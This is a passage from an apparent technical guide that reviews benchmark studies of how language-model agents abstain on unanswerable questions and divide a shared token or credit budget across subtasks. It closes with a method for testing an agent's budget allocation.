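A good plan also leaves out questions that have no answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 datasets to test whether models abstain, that is, decline to give a definite answer. One example gives a drug's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, but leaves out the dog's weight. One of the datasets, GPQA-Abstain, consists of science questions with all the background before the final question removed.

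Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models developers had trained them from, even in mathematics and science. The reasoning models often expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

Al Nazi and Roy Dipta mixed unanswerable questions from GPQA-Abstain into pools of ordinary ones and measured detection, the share of unanswerable questions that a plan leaves out. Detection ranged from 0 to 0.76 across the 30 configurations, and on average 51% of a plan's tokens went to unanswerable questions.

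Extended reasoning improved detection in this test. For the ten models that ran both ways, it averaged 0.26 without extended reasoning and 0.47 with it. A plan can raise its detection just by leaving out more questions of every kind, so the researchers also calculated

discrimination = detection + share of answerable questions included − 1

which is zero for a plan that treats both kinds alike. Discrimination rose from 0.14 to 0.45 and improved for all ten models. The highest detection, 0.76, came from a Qwen model without extended reasoning whose discrimination was only 0.20, because it left out many answerable questions too.

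A smaller test in the same study had suggested the opposite, but it compared Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, which differ in more than reasoning. The ten matched pairs are better evidence, but the budget doesn't count tokens used for planning, so a model with extended reasoning could work on the questions while it planned.

More recent results agree with those of Kirichenko and colleagues when models have to answer instead of plan. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models from six families were worse at abstaining than at answering, and that this gap was larger than in the corresponding ordinary models. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tested instructions for robots, GPT-5.4 abstained less often at higher reasoning levels. Leaving a question out of a plan may be easier for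 a model than declining to answer it.

Models often have the evidence they need to abstain. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but still fail to abstain. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models identified the missing information within roughly the first quarter of their reasoning but kept reasoning. People in a comparison experiment took about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. When the researchers trained four small models with a penalty for reasoning after they had identified the missing information, abstention improved by 14.7% on average and the reasoning became 44% shorter.

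A builder can have the model judge whether each question is answerable before it allocates any tokens. If the model has tools, it also has to judge whether a search could supply the missing information. The heat-pump agent should leave Portugal out of the plan only if it has evidence that nobody publishes the figure.

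## Testing how an agent spends a shared budget while it works

Testing whether an agent notices that a subtask is going badly and moves its budget elsewhere requires real runs in which several subtasks share one budget, because a plan made in advance can't show this. A low score in such a run could mean that the agent allocated its budget poorly or that the model can't solve the problems at all, so the test also has to measure what the same model achieves on each problem alone.

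### How R^3-Bench works

Wang and colleagues built R^3-Bench from six-problem contests, 50 each in competition mathematics, competitive programming and abstract reasoning (generated puzzles). Every contest has three easy problems, two medium ones and one hard one, in random order. A problem counts as easy if three reference models needed few tokens for it. These difficulty labels are hidden from the models being tested.

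Each model takes the contests in two settings. Without tools, it writes all its answers in one response, and the budget limits its output tokens. With tools, it works in a command-line environment, and the budget limits actions that compute something, such as running a program or searching a text. Reasoning and writing files don't count toward the budget. The agent sees how many actions remain but gets no feedback on whether its answers are right.

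The budgets are relative to each model's habits. The researchers measure how much a model uses on a contest with no limit, then give it 20% or 80% of that amount. They also run every problem alone at five budgets, between 5% and 80% of the model's usual total for a whole contest, with five runs at each. These 25 runs give the problem's response curve, and two reference scores come from them:

- The response-curve oracle gives each problem one of the five budgets or nothing. It tries all 46,656 combinations and keeps the one with the most expected right answers that fits the contest's budget.
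- The equal-split replay counts a problem as solved if at least one of its 25 runs was right and used no more than a sixth of the contest's budget.

Suppose the contest's budget is 20,000 tokens. The model solves the hard problem in three out of five runs when given 20,000 tokens, and solves each of four other problems in four out of five runs when given 5,000. The oracle gives those four problems 5,000 tokens each, for an expected 3.2 right answers, compared with 0.6 from using the whole budget on the hard problem.

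### Results for six models

The table shows right answers per contest, averaged over the three fields, with the agent's score before the oracle's.

| Model | No tools, 20% | No tools, 80% | Tools, 20% | Tools, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.99 / 3.69 | 3.30 / 4.78 | 3.81 / 5.08 | 4.23 / 5.36 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2.57 / 3.57 | 3.86 / 5.00 | 4.01 / 4.35 | 4.83 / 5.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.38 / 2.82 | 2.05 / 3.33 | 3.43 / 4.33 | 4.09 / 5.07 |
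| Hy-3 | 1.72 / 2.92 | 3.28 / 4.24 | 1.34 / 3.17 | 1.25 / 4.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.58 / 1.50 | 2.23 / 2.89 | 2.45 / 3.96 | 4.64 / 5.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.07 / 3.10 | 3.13 / 4.20 | 3.49 / 3.97 | 4.83 / 5.15 |

The oracle beat the agent in 71 of the 72 combinations of model, field, setting and budget, and tied with it in the other. The average gap was 1.16 right answers without tools and 1.06 with them. The gap with tools falls to 0.81 if we leave out Hy-3, which did worse with tools than without.

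Six of the 36 results with tools came within 5% of the oracle, four of them from Claude Opus 4.8. These results are weaker evidence of good allocation than they look, because four of the six came from budgets of only one to three actions. In the tied case, Opus had one action for six mathematics problems and got 4.46 right on average. It must have solved most of them by reasoning alone, so it had almost no allocating to do.

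Some of the budgets in the tests without tools are also too small to be informative. GPT-5.5 and Opus ran with thinking turned off, which made their usual responses short. At the 20% budget, GPT-5.5 had 36 tokens for six abstract-reasoning problems, barely enough to write six answers. These scores don't show how either model would allocate its budget when it can reason at length.

Presenting six problems together might distract a model even if it allocates its budget well. To test this, the researchers showed DeepSeek and Qwen all six problems but asked for an answer to only one, with a generous budget. Scores fell by only 1.1 percentage points on average, so distraction explains little of the gap, although Qwen lost 8.3 points on programming with tools.

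### Where the budget went

Without tools, models spent too many tokens on whichever problem came first. At the 20% budget, the first problem took between 20.5% and 52.9% of a model's output, when an equal share would have been 16.7%. At the 80% budget, it took between 16.9% and 23.5%. All six models were less accurate on the last problem than on the first at both budgets, although the order was unrelated to difficulty. Between 41% and 75% of output went to problems that the model got wrong. A builder can reduce the harm from this bias by having code put the subtasks with the highest expected gain per token first.

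Ten annotators read the records of the runs and assigned a main cause to each problem that the oracle solved and the agent missed. When the agents had tools and a 20% budget, the most common cause for four of the six models was that the agent had used its budget on other problems. This accounted for 42% of GLM's misses, 59% of Opus's, 66% of GPT-5.5's and 95% of Hy-3's. In one run, for example, DeepSeek-V4-Chat used all ten of its actions writing, repairing and testing a program for one easy problem, and the program still failed. It never opened the other five problems, four of which it had solved in two actions each when given them individually.

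At the 80% budget, agents more often gave up too early. DeepSeek, GLM, Hy-3 and GPT-5.5 most often missed a problem because they started it, made some progress and stopped without submitting an answer. At both budgets, Qwen, unlike the others, missed problems mostly because it reached them too late. An agent with a tight budget therefore needs a limit on each subtask, while one with a looser budget needs to check for unfinished work before it ends the job.

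The annotators also checked whether models changed strategy in response to new evidence. Four models did so in 38.5–63.4% of their runs with tools, while Hy-3 and GPT-5.5 never did. However, frequent changes didn't guarantee a better score. DeepSeek was the only model to make well-justified changes in more than half of its runs across both settings, yet at 80% with tools its gap was 1.12 right answers, compared with 0.72 for GPT-5.5. The annotators could count only changes that the model wrote down, so they may have missed some of GPT-5.5's.

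### How far to trust the oracle

Luck inflates the oracle's score, because the oracle picks the budget at which a problem did best and scores the problem on those same runs. Suppose a model's true success rate on a problem is 50% at each of three allowed budgets. With five runs at each, the best of the three observed success rates would average 68%. The oracle would then count 0.68 correct answers on average for that problem, although the expected number under any allocation is at most 0.5.

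The bias may be larger than that. Wang and colleagues say they ran every contest and every budget level five times, but most of the published scores look like single runs. For example, each accuracy for medium problems is based on 100 problems, and nearly all of these accuracies are whole percentages, whereas five runs would often give fractions such as 57.8%. Most of the oracle's scores follow the same pattern. With one run at each of the three budgets, the oracle would count the 50% problem as solved 88% of the time.

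Other features make the oracle too strict. It counts a problem's whole allowance as used even if the run finished early, and it can choose from only five budgets. At the 20% level, the smallest is a quarter of the contest's budget, so without tools the oracle should be able to fit in at most four problems. Yet three of the 18 published oracle scores for that condition are above 4, so the researchers must have calculated at least some of them in another way. The gap between the agents and the oracle is good evidence that agents waste part of their budget, but its size is uncertain.

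The equal-split comparison is weaker still. According to the abstract, an equal split beat three of the six models without tools at the 80% budget, but according to the results section it beat four: DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Opus. The scores appear only in a chart, so the tables can't be used to check which count is right. The replay also favors the equal split, because one success in 25 runs is enough for a problem to count as solved. If all 25 runs fit within the equal share, a problem that the model solves only 10% of the time has a 93% chance of counting as solved, rather than the 10% chance it would have in a real equal split.

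Wang and colleagues also conclude that general capability doesn't predict allocation, but they tested this on only five models. They compared the models' gaps with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than fifty benchmarks. The rank correlation averaged −0.29 (a negative value means that more capable models had smaller gaps). None of the 12 individual correlations was statistically significant, but with five models, only a perfect rank correlation could have been. At the 80% budget the average was −0.48, so more capable models may well waste less when the budget is looser, though there are too few data to tell.

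### Two scheduling rules

The researchers tested whether simple rules, enforced by code, could recover some of the loss. One rule makes the agent spend an action on every problem before it spends a second on any. The other adds that once the agent has tried every problem, it may check an unchanged answer only once more. Three models used the rules with tools at the 20% budget.

| Field and model | Actions allowed | No rule | Try every problem first | Also limit checks | Oracle |
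|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, DeepSeek | 7 | 2.60 | 4.10 | 3.86 | 4.90 |
| Programming, GLM | 7 | 2.02 | 2.92 | 2.66 | 3.90 |
| Programming, Hy-3 | 8 | 1.00 | 1.56 | 1.36 | 3.00 |
| Mathematics, DeepSeek | 2 | 4.48 | 4.56 | 4.90 | 5.28 |
| Mathematics, GLM | 3 | 4.48 | 4.04 | 4.20 | 4.58 |
| Mathematics, Hy-3 | 2 | 1.80 | 1.64 | 1.58 | 3.38 |
| Abstract reasoning, DeepSeek | 2 | 4.36 | 4.32 | 4.72 | 5.06 |
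| Abstract reasoning, GLM | 2 | 3.78 | 4.10 | 4.44 | 4.52 |
| Abstract reasoning, Hy-3 | 2 | 1.22 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 3.14 |

At least one rule beat the unrestricted agent in six of the nine rows. If the rules had no effect, this would happen in six rows on average, because the unrestricted agent would have the highest of the three scores in a third of the rows by chance. With one run of 50 contests, chance could also change the difference between two scores by up to about 0.5.

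The programming results are much more convincing. Both rules helped all three models, and trying every problem first raised DeepSeek's score by 1.5 correct answers. In one contest, DeepSeek without a rule used six of its seven actions on two problems and solved two problems overall. With both rules, it worked on all six problems and solved four.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between fields to the quality of the feedback. A compiler error or a failed test shows whether a program needs more work, while a quick attempt at a mathematics problem reveals little about whether more effort would succeed. This is plausible, but the budgets could also explain the difference. In mathematics and abstract reasoning, the agent had only two or three actions for six problems, so the first rule in effect just banned spending two actions on the same problem. The limit on checks could never take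 effect there, so any difference between the last two rules must come from chance or from the wording of the instructions. To compare the fields fairly, the researchers would have to repeat the test with enough actions to try every problem.

Trying every subtask once is a good default for a coding agent when the budget covers it with some left over. The research agent with 50,000 tokens and twenty findings has enough for only five rechecks, so it has to choose them using signals it already has.

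### A programming contest with priced actions

R^3-Bench gives every problem the same value. *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes USACOArena, a test in which the agent also has to weigh problems worth different amounts. Each contest has 12 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, three at each of four levels worth 1, 2, 5 and 10 points. The agent has 20 million credits to spend on hints, test runs and model calls, which are charged in proportion to their price. After each action it sees its credits used, its score and the leaderboard. A wrong submission counts against it only in a tie-break.

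Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 14.0 of the 54 points and used 13.8 million credits. GPT-5-Codex averaged 9.4 and used 4.7 million, leaving about three quarters of its budget unspent, but its best score was higher, at 29 compared with Gemini's 19. Zhou and colleagues conclude that Gemini won by attempting more problems, while GPT-5-Codex tried only those it was confident about. The rules favour Gemini's approach because failed submissions carry almost no penalty. GPT-5-Codex's caution might work better in a report for a client, where a wrong figure can do more harm than a missing one.

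Zhou and colleagues also argue that capability, not budget, limits the best agents. In one contest, halving Gemini's credits cut its score from 13.2 to 8.3, but doubling them produced a score of 13.0. Their data suggest that allocation may be a third limit. They ran Gemini on each problem separately, with up to about 10 million credits per problem. The problems it solved were worth an average of 24 points per contest, and the successful runs for each contest used less than 20 million credits in total. Measured against those 24 points, Gemini's regret in the contests was about 42%.

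The same runs can provide an equal-split baseline. If each problem gets a twelfth of the credits and counts only if Gemini solved it within that amount, the average is 16.0 points, slightly above what Gemini scored when it divided the credits itself. The difference is too small to rely on, because Gemini tried each problem alone only once and a single success at the top level adds 10 points to a contest. But there is no evidence here that Gemini's own allocation was better than an equal one.

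Changing the value of the problems may also have made Gemini do worse. In one variation, the four levels were worth 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 points, and Gemini averaged 19.7 over three runs. If those are raw points, it can't have solved any 100-point problems, although it had solved two of that contest's three alone. It may have spent its credits on the 1,000-point problems, which it had also failed to solve alone.

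The variations used only three runs each, and the results are noisy. GPT-5-Codex scored 12.0 with the standard budget and 4.3 with both half and double that amount, a pattern that budget size does not plausibly explain. Even two copies of Gemini playing each other rarely tied. Zhou and colleagues found that an early success tended to lead to more, while an agent that began with an unsolvable problem often used up much of its budget and then became too cautious. An agent's score in a single run is therefore weak evidence of how well it allocates its budget.

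### Tests on newer models

Later tests cover newer models, but most measure only part of the problem. *AllocBench* (2026) tests how well an agent decides when to invest part of its budget in a tool that it may or may not reuse in later tasks. Four frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, followed a deliberate allocation policy when the choice was presented in abstract form. None did so when they had to build the tools by writing scripts. For all but GPT-5.6 Sol, having to write code was enough to disrupt the policy. A builder therefore can't assume that an agent will allocate its budget in its real job the way it does in a word problem.

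*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) gives reasoning models an exam with visible point values and a single budget of reasoning tokens for all the questions. The score is the percentage of available points earned, so a model gains more by solving one 10-point question than several 1-point ones. The paper concludes that the models fail to ration their computation.

The strongest models of late 2026 have been tested with a separate budget for each task. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) asks agents to recreate the contributions of computer science papers. Claude Opus 5.5 did best overall, passing 58% of its runs, but which agent led depended on how much each could spend per run. A builder should therefore compare agents at the budget the agents will have.

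*Infrathon* (2026) gave six models, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 12 or 24 hours to speed up AI software. In 51 of 150 runs, the agent set a new best score after going at least a quarter of its time without improvement. Stopping every stalled run would have lost those gains, though it would also have freed time for other tasks if they had shared a budget.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) compares those two uses of a shared token budget. Its allocation policy chooses which task to try next using a running estimate of each task's chance of success, with some randomness so that it keeps learning. In one test with 2 million tokens, this policy solved 37.9 tasks on average, compared with 15.7 for taking the tasks in turn with a cap on the length of each attempt. Stopping runs that looked likely to fail, without choosing among tasks,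 did no better than taking them in turn. Adding such a monitor to the allocation policy didn't help either. This was a fair test of the monitor, because the researchers tuned its thresholds on separate tasks and didn't count the monitoring itself against the budget.

Training can also teach an agent to work within a budget. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) trained Qwen models with 4 and 9 billion parameters using rewards that penalise overspending. These agents succeeded within budget more often than agents rewarded only for success, including at budgets they hadn't seen in training. Each task had its own budget, so this doesn't show that agents would learn to move tokens from one task to another.

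### Testing one's own agent

A builder can combine the best parts of these tests by using past jobs whose subtasks now have known answers, such as the heat-pump figures from three years ago.

1. Give each subtask a value that reflects its effect on the final result. The score is then the value of the right answers divided by the total value. For a single sales total, use the error in the total instead.
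2. Run each subtask alone at four or so budgets, at least six times each, with the same prompts and tools as in the real job. Record all the tokens used, including those the agent reads.
3. Run the agent on whole jobs under an enforced limit, at two or three budgets. Shuffle the order of the subtasks between runs, and make sure that even the smallest budget leaves the agent a real choice of what to work on.
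4. Run two baselines under the same limit. One splits the budget equally, and the other takes subtasks in random order until the budget runs out. These should be new runs, not replays of the most successful old ones.
5. Build a held-out oracle. Choose the best allocation using half of the single-subtask runs, then score it using the other half.
6. Charge every method for its own planning, monitoring and progress checks.
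7. Calculate confidence intervals from the differences between methods on the same jobs.

Holding out half the runs for scoring keeps luck from inflating the oracle's score. In the earlier example, where the true success rate was 50% at every budget, the oracle would still pick whichever budget looked best, but it would average 50% on the held-out runs. Because the oracle chooses based on only a few runs, it will sometimes choose badly, so its score may slightly understate what a perfectly informed agent could achieve.

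With thirty subtasks, four budgets and six runs of each combination, the second step takes 720 runs. At an average of 10,000 tokens each, that is 7.2 million tokens, or 144 times the heat-pump agent's revision budget. Testing this much is worthwhile only for an agent that will do many similar jobs. A builder with a smaller testing budget can skip the response curves and the oracle and compare the agent with just the two baselines. That is enough to show whether the agent's own allocation is worth the tokens it uses.

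The precision of the test depends more on the number of jobs than on the number of subtasks in each. Suppose the difference between the agent and an equal split has a standard deviation of 1.5 right answers per job. With 50 jobs, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.4 either side of the average, so a true advantage of 0.3 would often go undetected. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 200 jobs. Repeated runs of the same job reduce the noise from the model's randomness but not the differences between jobs, so the builder should average each job's runs before calculating the interval.

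If the agent scores well below the oracle, two more comparisons can help find the cause. The first is to repeat the runs that hit the budget limit, this time without enforcing it. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which gave agents 5 million tokens to build a cheap system that could do a task in their place, did this for all 21 runs that had hit the limit. Some agents improved substantially, so they had kept poor track of their budget, but many weak results had other causes. The second comparison is to let the agent choose the subtasks while ordinary code sets how much to spend on each. If the score rises, the agent is choosing well and the builder should let code set the amounts. If it doesn't, the agent probably needs better signals about which subtasks would gain from more spending.
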